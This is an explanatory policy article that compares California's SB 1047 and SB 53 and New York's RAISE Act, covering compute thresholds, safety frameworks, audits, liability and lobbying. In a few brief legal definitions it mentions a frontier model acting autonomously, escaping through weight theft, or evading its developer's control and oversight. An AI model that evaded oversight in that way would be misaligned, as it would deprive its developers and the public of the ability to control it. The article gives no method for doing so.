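# State frontier AI transparency laws: consolidation or retreat?

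## What would count as consolidation, and what as retreat?

State frontier AI transparency laws require developers of the most powerful artificial intelligence models to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious safety incidents to a state authority. California enacted the first, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (usually called SB 53), in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027, and lawmakers in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts have taken up similar bills. All of these came after SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

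Some leading developers had been publishing safety policies since 2023, and the debate over the new laws is largely about how the laws changed that practice. On one view, the states consolidated it by turning promises that companies could withdraw into legal duties, which later legislatures could add to. On the other view, the states retreated by giving up the stronger duties in SB 1047 and giving official standing to weak self-regulation.

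### Which models, and which developers

In ordinary use, a frontier model is a general-purpose AI model about as capable as the best in existence. A statute needs a more precise definition that a company's lawyers can apply before anybody knows what the model can do. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act set the threshold at a total of 10^26 computing operations used in training, the stage at which computers repeatedly adjust a model's numerical parameters until its output fits the data. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,000 years to reach that total, while 100,000 such chips running without pause would need about twelve days.

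Legislators favor compute because developers can calculate it in advance and because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the threshold of 10^26 operations to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It cites a May 2026 count by the research group Epoch AI, which listed only three models above that threshold (two from xAI, one from OpenAI) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The European Union's AI Act applies its heaviest duties from 10^25 upward. Developers seldom disclose their training compute, so Epoch's figures are outside estimates, and the true number of models above 10^26 may well be higher.

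A fixed threshold also goes out of date. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) reports the criticism that SB 1047's threshold, also 10^26, could capture routine development while missing smaller models that reached dangerous capabilities through more efficient training. In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom similarly warned that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as large ones or more so. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 with a purported cost of only $6 million, was a concrete example of this concern, although CSIS adds that the training behind it seems to have cost much more.

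SB 1047 paired compute with a training cost of at least $100 million. SB 53 uses company revenue instead of training cost, and puts its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million. This spares small firms most of the compliance work, but it leaves a gap because a well-funded laboratory can train a very large model before it has much revenue. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has proposed a federal threshold that would narrow the gap. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarizes the proposal as covering developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion.

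### Safety frameworks before the law

A safety framework is a document in which a developer describes how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Six companies then published outlines of their safety policies for Britain's AI safety summit that autumn, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.

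In most frameworks, the developer describes how a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as by helping someone build a biological weapon, and sets a capability threshold, the level of skill at which the model would make that catastrophe markedly easier to bring about. It tests its models against the threshold, typically during training and before release. The developer commits that, if a model reaches the threshold, it will put specified safeguards in place or, in many frameworks, hold the model back. OpenAI's framework, as METR quoted it in December 2025, has two thresholds. A model that gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat counts as "High", and OpenAI promised not to deploy such a model until safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat counts as "Critical" and requires safeguards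 while it is still in development.

Governments gave the practice a common form at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen organizations agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. In the text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories promise to define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how they will stay below it, and publish a framework by the next summit, in France. If they cannot reduce the risk far enough, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The text sets no penalty for breaking these commitments.

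Compliance was partial. Four more companies joined after Seoul, and by December 2025, ten months after the French summit, twelve of the twenty had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung had issued narrower or different documents. All twelve companies with frameworks had signed the Seoul text, but some of the frameworks omitted its hardest promise. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine and for halting development in eight.

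Four developers had agreed at the earlier British summit to open their systems to testing before release, but Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) repeated a Politico report that three of them had yet to give the agreed access by late April 2024. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Tech Monitor quoted at the time, called the Seoul commitments an important step but said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

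Companies do sometimes restrain themselves voluntarily. In April 2026 Anthropic offered its Mythos model only to vetted organizations because the model was skilled at finding security vulnerabilities in software. CSIS thinks the decision shows both the promise and the limits of self-governance, because it was consistent with the Seoul pledge, but no authority could have compelled it and another company might have decided otherwise.

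### Disclosure, pre-deployment duties and liability

How much a statute changes that position depends on the tool legislators choose. Suppose a developer's own tests show that its new model gives expert-level help in releasing a pathogen.

Under a disclosure rule, the developer must publish its framework and its risk assessment, and perhaps notify the state, but it can still release the model. Any pressure to hold back comes from people who read the documents, such as customers, investors, journalists and officials. A pre-deployment duty is a legal condition that the developer must meet before it uses or releases the model. The version of the RAISE Act that the New York legislature passed in June 2025 contained one. As Phillips-Robins and Singer describe it, that version barred a developer from deploying a model in the state if doing so created an "unreasonable" risk of an incident with more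 than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Liability applies after harm has occurred. Under a duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable precautions against harming others, the developer decides whether to release the model, and a court later decides whether its precautions were good enough.

The tools differ in who has to judge the risk, and when. Disclosure demands the least of the state, which doesn't have to decide how much danger is acceptable. A pre-deployment duty requires someone to decide that before release, using testing methods that are still immature. Liability leaves the judgment until after the harm has happened, which is a weakness when the harm is a mass-casualty event. An independent audit, in which an outside body checks whether a developer follows its framework or the law, can support any of these tools.

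SB 1047 combined all three tools. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act rely mainly on disclosure, though SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. The main dates are as follows.

- **February 2024:** State Senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047, which in the form that DLA Piper's *California's SB-1047* (2024) describes would have required developers to make safety determinations before training a model.
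- **September 2024:** Newsom vetoes the bill, on September 29 according to the legislative record in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024).
- **July to December 2025:** The US Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill; Newsom signs SB 53 in September; in December Governor Kathy Hochul signs the RAISE Act, and President Trump orders the creation of a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws.
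- **January to July 2026:** SB 53 takes effect, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports, would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.
- **November and December 2026:** Democrats win both houses of Congress and Trahan reworks the bill to override only less stringent state laws, as Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026); on December 2 there is still no comprehensive federal law, as Keith notes in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

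### The problem of the baseline

People who agree on every one of these dates can still disagree about whether they show consolidation or retreat, because some compare the laws with earlier bills and others with having no law at all. The Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, a newsletter from September 2025, makes both comparisons accurately. It calls SB 53 the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047, and it says that with the governor's signature California would become the first US state to regulate catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines that term, roughly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

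Neither starting point is neutral. SB 1047 passed the legislature but never took effect, so anyone who counts its missing duties as a loss must assume they could have become law under another governor or in a narrower draft. Starting from no law at all creates the opposite bias, because almost every statute then looks like progress, even one that only describes what companies already do.

Companies' voluntary practice in 2025 is a more demanding baseline for judging the state laws than no law at all, and the comparison gives a mixed result. SB 53 added deadlines and civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which no company had imposed on itself. But a company's voluntary pledge can be stricter than the law that followed it when it comes to withholding dangerous models. The Seoul signatories had promised to withhold a model whose risks they could not contain. CSIS finds no consensus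 among the states for making that promise a legal requirement, and New York removed such a requirement from its final text.

### Four tests

Looking at what the laws do once they are in force is more useful than choosing a baseline, which will not settle whether they are consolidation or retreat. This section uses four tests to assess the laws' effects, and a law can pass one and fail another.

1. Do the duties survive changes of company policy and of politics? A company can rewrite a voluntary framework when it likes, and the Seoul text allows for this so long as the company explains itself in public. Consolidation would mean that a developer that drops its safeguards breaks the law. The law must also outlast its opponents. The White House wrote in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to a Utah bill with the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53, and the bill died in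 the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Congress could go further and displace state laws already in force, which lawyers call preemption.

2. Do they reach developers who would not have volunteered? The companies that matter here are the Seoul signatories that never published a framework and those that never signed. If a law covers only the firms that had already written frameworks, it may bind them more tightly, but it brings in nobody new. Much depends on where the compute and revenue thresholds fall.

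3. Do they change conduct? A developer can publish a better document without testing more thoroughly, adding a safeguard or delaying a release. It may also do all of those things for reasons of its own, so good evidence would show a change after the law took effect, or a difference between companies inside and outside its scope. There was room for improvement. CSIS cites ratings by the organization SaferAI in which the best company scored 34 percent for the maturity of its risk management, and a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute in which only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks.

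4. Do legislators build stronger rules on them? A law can serve as a floor, a minimum that other laws may exceed, or as a ceiling, a maximum that they may not. A ceiling need not be written down. CSIS suggests that the final version of SB 53 may have had a "lock-in effect", since the New York and Massachusetts texts moved quickly toward it once it existed. Later statutes that added audits, pre-deployment duties or liability would point to consolidation. A run of copies would point to retreat, and so would a federal law that made disclosure the most that any state may demand.

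## What would SB 1047 have required, and why was it vetoed?

People who call the later laws a retreat are usually comparing them with SB 1047, so it matters what that bill contained. Senator Wiener amended it many times during 2024, and people kept repeating claims about early drafts after the text had changed. Newsom vetoed the enrolled bill, the final text that both houses had passed (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024).

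### Covered models and critical harms

The bill counted a model as a "covered model" if training it took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs. Developers would have had to estimate the cost using average cloud prices at the start of training. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on additional data, could also produce a covered model. A company that fine-tuned somebody else's covered model would have taken on a developer's full duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them.

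The original developer's duties extended to "derivatives" of its model, such as copies and versions combined with other software. The definition seems to contain a drafting error. Read literally, it included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so copies fine-tuned for less were excluded.

Starting in 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have revised both compute thresholds every year. It could not have changed the dollar amounts, which the bill tied to inflation.

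All the main duties referred to "critical harm", which meant any of the following:

- mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it;
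- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill did not define "mass casualties", though SB 53 later set a number. SB 1047 excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm that the developer's model had not caused or materially enabled. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), which urged legislators to vote no, objected that the bill's definition of harm was broad enough to include automated phishing campaigns. A phishing campaign could have qualified, but only if it did damage on the scale the bill listed.

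### From training to release

SB 1047 would have required a developer to write a safety and security protocol, the bill's name for a safety framework, before training a model. The protocol would have described the developer's tests, its safeguards and the conditions under which it would shut the model down, specifically enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. The developer would also have had to put senior staff in charge of compliance, review the protocol every year, publish a redacted copy and show the state attorney general the full version on request. Unlike a voluntary framework, the protocol would have been legally binding, and the developer would have had to implement it as written.

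At the same stage, the developer would have needed cybersecurity good enough to prevent theft, misuse and unsafe modification of the model, including by sophisticated and well-funded attackers. It would also have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and operation of the model and of every derivative under its control. Because this duty covered only what the developer controlled, a company that had published its model's weights, or numerical parameters, would not have had to be able to switch off copies on other people's computers.

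Before using or releasing the finished model, the developer would have had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and record the tests and results in enough detail for third parties to repeat the procedure. It would then have had to take reasonable care to install appropriate safeguards and, as far as possible, to make sure that investigators could trace harmful actions back to the model.

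The strictest provision would have barred a developer from releasing a covered model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. A laboratory that used a model that posed this risk internally, to write its commercial software, would therefore have broken the law even if no customer ever had access to the model.

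The bill set no numerical threshold for "unreasonable" and left the first judgment to the developer. It listed four considerations as relevant to reasonable care but not conclusive: the quality of the protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of developers with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks. The third consideration would have allowed the standard to rise as industry practice improved, but it could equally have allowed a low standard if industry practice was weak.

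### Audits, reports and customer checks

From January 2026, SB 1047 would have required each developer to hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with all these duties, and to publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. The Government Operations Agency would have issued binding rules for the audits. Auditors would have had to judge "reasonable care" as well as more easily checked matters, such as whether a company had run its promised tests. In a letter to Newsom about the amended bill, Anthropic (2024) worried that badly written rules could draw auditors away from the core safety questions.

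SB 1047 would have required a company's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign a compliance statement within 30 days of a model's first use or release and every year afterwards. The statement would have included an assessment of the risk that the company's protocol would fail to prevent a critical harm.

SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general, starting when they learned of it or had facts that made it reasonable to believe it had happened. Reportable incidents would have included the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of controls, and a model acting autonomously without a user's request, but only if the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

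The bill also barred developers from silencing or punishing employees who took concerns to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner. Employees could report an unreasonable risk of critical harm from any AI model, including one too small to be a covered model under the rest of the bill. Contractors and unpaid safety advisers counted as employees. Developers also had to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who used it.

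The bill would have imposed separate duties on operators of computing clusters with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second. When a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to collect identity and payment details, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, and be able to shut down the resources the customer was using.

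### Who could have sued, and for what

Opponents described the bill's liability rules as much stricter than they were. In its alert, the California Chamber of Commerce compared AI developers to engine makers who must guarantee that nobody will misuse an engine and are "automatically liable" for any harm from the finished car. The Chamber's *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework Permits Safe Innovation of AI* (2025) repeated the claim after the veto, saying that the bill would have required certain developers to guarantee that their models never led to certain harms.

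SB 1047 would not have imposed strict liability, under which whoever causes a harm pays for it, however careful they were. The state would have had to prove that a developer had violated the bill, and the duties to prevent harm mostly called for reasonable care. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, criticized an earlier draft for this reason, arguing that laboratories should face consequences for a catastrophe whether or not the attorney general could prove their safety plans inadequate.

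The release ban came closest to strict liability because it would have applied whenever the risk was unreasonable, even if the developer had done its best. But a disaster alone would not have proved that the risk had been unreasonable beforehand.

The bill also gave victims no new right to sue. The *You On AI Field Guide*, an online reference work, describes a "narrow private right of action for catastrophic harms", but the enrolled text gave the power to sue for violations to the attorney general. Its only private remedy was for employees, who could ask a court for an injunction if a developer had silenced or punished them for reporting concerns. The attorney general had these main remedies:

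| Violation | Did the state have to show harm or an imminent threat? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's breach that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety | Yes | A fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for later violations |
| Any breach of the bill | No | An injunction, or a court declaration that the conduct was unlawful |
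| Silencing or retaliating against an employee | No | The penalty in existing labor law |
| Breaches by cluster operators and auditors | No | Fines of up to $50,000, then $100,000, with a limit of $10 million for related violations |

A covered model cost at least $100 million in computing power, so the maximum fine for a first harmful violation would have been at least $10 million. For a training run costing $1 billion, the maximum would have been $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. The attorney general could also have sought monetary and punitive damages, although the bill did not specify whose losses these damages would cover.

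The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) described a power to hold developers liable for harm or imminent threats. That is accurate for the large fines, but the attorney general could also have asked a court to stop a release before anything had gone wrong, and this power gave the release ban its force. Anthropic called it a possible "vector for overreach". Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, had already argued in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

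Victims would have kept their existing right to sue for negligence, because the bill expressly preserved other legal remedies. Marcus's *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law* quotes the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, who argued that the liability provisions mostly clarified what would likely be the law anyway. He thought the clarification was useful because the law cannot deter people who do not know it applies to them. If he was right, the veto blocked the bill's new state powers and its clear public warning about liability, but left the underlying duty of care in place.

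### What the August amendments removed

The enrolled bill was already a compromise. In mid-August 2024, as the bill left the Assembly's appropriations committee, Wiener accepted amendments. *Guide to SB 1047*, a close reading of the bill by the blogger thezvi, traced them largely to Anthropic. The company said the result was about halfway between its own proposal and the original bill.

In Calvin's summary, the most important amendment limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. Under the previous version, the state could have fined a developer for failing to comply even if nobody was in danger. The amendments also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a standard familiar from negligence law, and removed perjury charges for false compliance certificates. They dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and moved its main tasks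 to the Government Operations Agency under a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. They also removed full shutdown and deletion of a model from the remedies a court could order.

Other changes added obligations. The earlier version required developers to send their full protocols and audit reports only to the new regulator. With the regulator gone, developers would have had to publish redacted versions. The amendments also required auditors to follow state regulations. These changes moved the bill some way toward disclosure a year before SB 53, but kept the release ban, the audits and the attorney general's power to seek an injunction.

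### Supporters and opponents

The Senate had passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1 in May, according to the bill history on LegiPlex. The Assembly passed a milder version by 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate approved the Assembly's changes by 30 to 9 the next day.

Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported it, and Hinton asked for "legislation with real teeth". Senator Scott Wiener's office wrote in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* that the bill "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made". This was true of the safety protocols, but the bill would also have allowed court orders and fines, which voluntary commitments do not carry.

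Anthropic did not fully endorse the bill. It thought the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs but said it was not certain. Its letter contains an early argument against relying on disclosure alone: companies could declare very weak safety practices and face only public disapproval. Anthropic therefore also wanted stronger incentives, possibly through liability or insurance rules.

The other large developers were less favorable. ThePrint reported that Google and Meta had written to Wiener with concerns, and that Meta warned the bill would make California unfavorable to AI development. OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill, arguing that federal agencies should handle national security threats such as biological weapons and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. According to ThePrint, OpenAI also thought the bill created an uncertain legal environment. Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter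 "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). His criticism was reasonable, although OpenAI did object to state bodies enforcing the safety protocols.

Business groups made similar arguments, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) said the requirements were premature and duplicated federal efforts. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California also wrote to Newsom with serious concerns. Two of them, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), still opposed the bill after the August amendments. They argued that the tests and standards it depended on were "significantly underdeveloped", and that regulators should control the physical materials for making weapons.

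Lofgren and Eshoo also feared that developers would stop publishing model weights. The bill's text gave some basis for this fear. The shutdown rule did not require developers to control published copies, but the release ban required them to consider what other people might do with those copies. Lofgren and Eshoo also named parts of the bill they liked, including the whistleblower protections and public reporting, both of which reappeared in SB 53.

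### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) accepted much of Wiener's case. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, wanted clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors, and thought that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. He differed from OpenAI and the business groups on this last point. His objections concerned how the bill selected models, how the public would likely react, and the evidence behind the bill.

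Newsom complained that the bill regulated models by size, without considering whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He also objected that it applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system. His description is largely correct. A covered model that only summarized emails would still have needed a protocol and a yearly audit. But the release ban depended on the risk of critical harm, and a general-purpose model that can help build a weapon can still do so when its owner sells it as an email assistant. Newsom's criteria are better suited to other dangers, such as a biased hiring tool or a leak of medical records.

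Newsom's related complaint, that the bill missed small but dangerous models, is harder to answer. The Government Operations Agency could have lowered the compute threshold, but the bill would still have excluded models that cost less than $100 million to train. Supporters liked that limit because it spared smaller companies. The California Chamber of Commerce had criticized the bill both for burdening startups and for being too narrow to catch cheap, efficient models, and no single threshold could have satisfied both criticisms. SB 53 also has the fault Newsom identified, because its compute and revenue tests both measure size.

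Newsom feared that the focus on large models would give the public a "false sense of security". Two provisions would have worked against this. Every compliance statement had to assess how the company's protocol might prove insufficient, and employees of large developers could report dangers from smaller models. Neither would have helped with small companies that the bill did not cover. SB 53 leaves a similar gap and has fewer checks on the documents that companies publish. It may still mislead people less, because it offers less assurance of safety. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote that the July 2025 draft of SB 53 set no particular standards for safety plans and simply required developers to explain what they do.

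Newsom's remaining objection was that the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" and might not keep pace with the technology. The bill's findings did claim, without citing any study, that AI could enable weapons of mass destruction. But in objecting that the bill might not keep pace, he overlooked its yearly revision of the compute thresholds, its annual reviews and each developer's freedom to design its own tests.

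The serious disagreement was over what to do while the science of testing is immature. Lofgren and Eshoo concluded that the state lacked the evidence for such a restrictive law. Anthropic agreed that the science was immature, but concluded that the law should push companies to develop it and leave the details to them. Anthropic's argument is persuasive for the protocols and the testing, which would have produced some of the missing evidence. It is weaker for the release ban, because a court asked to block a model would have needed reliable tests right away.

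SB 53 goes further toward meeting this objection, since it draws on the report of an expert working group that Newsom convened after the veto. Legislators still kept the compute threshold, but they dropped the release ban and the yearly audits. Newsom had not mentioned either in his veto message, except perhaps in his general complaint about stringent standards.

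## What does California's SB 53 require?

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to publish a report with each new frontier model. It also forbids them to mislead the public about catastrophic risks. Senator Wiener based the bill on an expert report that Newsom commissioned when he vetoed SB 1047. For part of 2025, the bill was considerably stricter than the version Newsom signed.

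### The California Report

In September 2024 Newsom asked three people to lead a working group on frontier models: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group published its final report in June 2025. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, took no position on any bill but set out eight principles under the heading "trust but verify". Their main recommendations were that:

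- developers publish more about their safety practices and pre-release tests, following clear standards that policymakers write;
- independent evaluators test models, with a "safe harbor", or legal protection, for doing so;
- the law protect whistleblowers;
- the state collect reports of harm after release;
- lawmakers make thresholds easy to update, and be ready to replace compute with another measure.

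The working group also answered Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis. It argued that evidence for policy includes simulations, adversarial testing and the history of other industries, as well as harms that have already happened. On that view, a legislature can base a law on evidence before a catastrophe happens.

The argument for verification was that disclosure can reveal only what developers know, and developers alone don't fully understand their models' risks. In passages quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the working group argued that outside evaluators are more numerous, have more varied backgrounds and lack commercial ties to the developer. It pointed to energy companies, whose own simulations had predicted serious harms, and suggested that independent assessment could have helped policymakers limit the damage.

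The report barely covers liability. None of its eight principles mentions it or proposes a ban on releasing dangerous models. The committee quotes one passage that does discuss liability, but as a benefit to companies, since a developer that can show it follows best practice may face less exposure in court. Wiener presented SB 53 as an application of the report, so he could cite its recommendations for disclosure and outside evaluation, but it had none for a duty of care.

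### The bill expands in July 2025

SB 53 began in January 2025 as a statement of intent. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which collects the bill's successive texts, shows that it was then amended to include two of the less contentious parts of SB 1047, whistleblower protections and a proposed public computing cluster called CalCompute. The Senate passed this narrow version 37–0.

On July 8, three weeks after the California Report came out, Wiener added the transparency rules. Developers that trained models with more than 10^26 operations would have had to publish a "safety and security protocol", a transparency report with each new model, and their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they used internally. They would also have had to report serious incidents to the attorney general. From 2027 the attorney general could have redefined "large developer" by regulation, but could not have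 extended the term to companies with fewer resources or far behind the frontier.

SB 53's sponsors were the Secure AI Project and two groups that had sponsored SB 1047, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. In a joint letter, supporters described the bill's demands on large companies as "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". They meant to reassure legislators, but critics who think the law changes little could also cite this description.

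The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wanted a stricter bill and cited the California Report in support. For its hearing on July 16 it proposed amendments, and Wiener agreed to them. These were the most important:

- **Audits.** From 2030, an independent auditor would check every year whether a developer had substantially complied with its own protocol. The auditor would also identify passages too vague for anyone to tell. The committee chose 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow.
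- **Thresholds.** Developers would publish their capability thresholds and disclose whether each new model had reached one.
- **Reasons for release.** Developers would explain every decision to release a model. The July 8 draft had asked for this only if the release would pose a catastrophic risk.
- **Shutdown.** Developers would disclose whether they could promptly shut down the copies of a model they controlled. Unlike SB 1047, the bill would not have required them to have that ability.
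- **Fines.** The July 8 draft had left the amounts blank. The committee proposed a scale that rose to $10 million for repeated, knowing violations that created a serious danger.
- **Scope.** The number of deaths or serious injuries in the definition of catastrophic risk fell from more than 100 to more than 50. To spare startups, the committee also added a revenue threshold of $100 million, a figure that Anthropic had used in its own transparency proposal.

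The committee defended the audits by comparing developers that assess themselves to students who grade their own exams. It also noted that the RAISE Act, which the New York legislature had just passed, included audits.

### What the final rewrites removed

Legislators rewrote the bill twice more before it passed. The first rewrite removed the audits and raised the revenue threshold to $500 million. The texts at CalMatters don't identify who asked for either change. The business groups' letters in the committee's analysis don't settle the question, because they addressed the July 8 draft, which contained no audits. The first rewrite also required developers to "comply with" their protocols, while the committee's July draft had required them only to write, implement and publish them.

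The second rewrite produced the text that became law. Here the record says more about who wanted what. The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups had told the committee in July that they would oppose the bill unless legislators amended it. The final text met many of their requests:

| Subject | What the business groups requested in July | What the final text did |
|---|---|---|
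| Detail in the protocol | Permission to write in general terms, since specifics could help attackers and tie developers to outdated methods | Replaced a description "in specific detail" with an account of how the developer "approaches" each topic |
| Transparency report | Reliance on existing model cards, with only a high-level summary of tests | Accepted model cards and asked for summaries |
| Attorney general's rulemaking | Limits on the power to decide who is covered | Replaced the power with yearly recommendations to the legislature |
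| False statements | A ban limited to intentional, or at least reckless, falsehoods | Exempted statements that were both reasonable and made in good faith |
| Catastrophic risk | Exclusions for public information and for minor contributions to a harm | Added both exclusions |
| Whistleblowers | A smaller protected group, without contractors in the definition of "employee" | Limited the new protections to employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents |
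| Time to correct violations | At least 60 days | Removed the 30 days that the committee had offered for minor first violations |

The overlap suggests that the business groups had influence, though others may have asked for the same changes in private. The rewrite also made changes that the groups had not mentioned in their published arguments. Developers would no longer have to disclose whether they could shut a model down. They would send confidential summaries of their assessments of internal use to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, instead of publishing the assessments. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million.

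Legislators also softened the bill's account of the danger. Earlier versions cited "growing evidence" that carelessly developed AI could pose catastrophic risks, while the enacted version states that "there is concern" about such risks. Another finding in the law closely follows the California Report's list of key transparency instruments but omits third-party evaluations. The July draft also omitted them, so the bill's findings never fully reflected the "verify" half of the report.

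### Who and what the law covers

The final text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other material changes. The developer must itself have used, or intend to use, that much computing power. This seems to exclude a company that fine-tunes another company's frontier model with little computing power.

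The revenue test for large frontier developers is based on the previous calendar year. Frontier developers below the threshold must still publish a basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. But the law's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company, including a well-funded laboratory with little revenue, could break the publication, incident or false-statement rules without facing a fine under the law.

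The definition of catastrophic risk determines what the frameworks and risk assessments have to address. The harm must come from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
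- evades the control of its developer or user.

These routes leave a gap. The July drafts covered a model that could "assist in a cyberattack", but the enacted definition covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. An attack on a power grid would probably fall outside the definition if a criminal directed the model step by step, however much damage the attack did. SB 1047 would have covered a model that gave precise instructions for such an attack if the damage was large enough.

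### The frontier AI framework

A large frontier developer must write a framework, implement it, comply with it and publish it prominently on its website. The framework has to describe how the developer approaches ten topics:

1. using national and international standards and industry best practices;
2. setting capability thresholds for catastrophic risk and assessing whether models have reached them;
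3. applying safeguards on the basis of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report;
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
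9. organizing internal governance so that staff carry out these processes;
10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

The law lists the topics but lets each developer decide how to address them. One company could set its biological threshold at the point where a model helps a novice make a known pathogen, and another at the point where it helps an expert make a new one. Both could comply, even though the second would let far more dangerous models go without extra safeguards. The fourth topic also doesn't require a developer to hold back a model that fails its review. The developer only has to explain how it takes the review into account, unless its own framework promises more.

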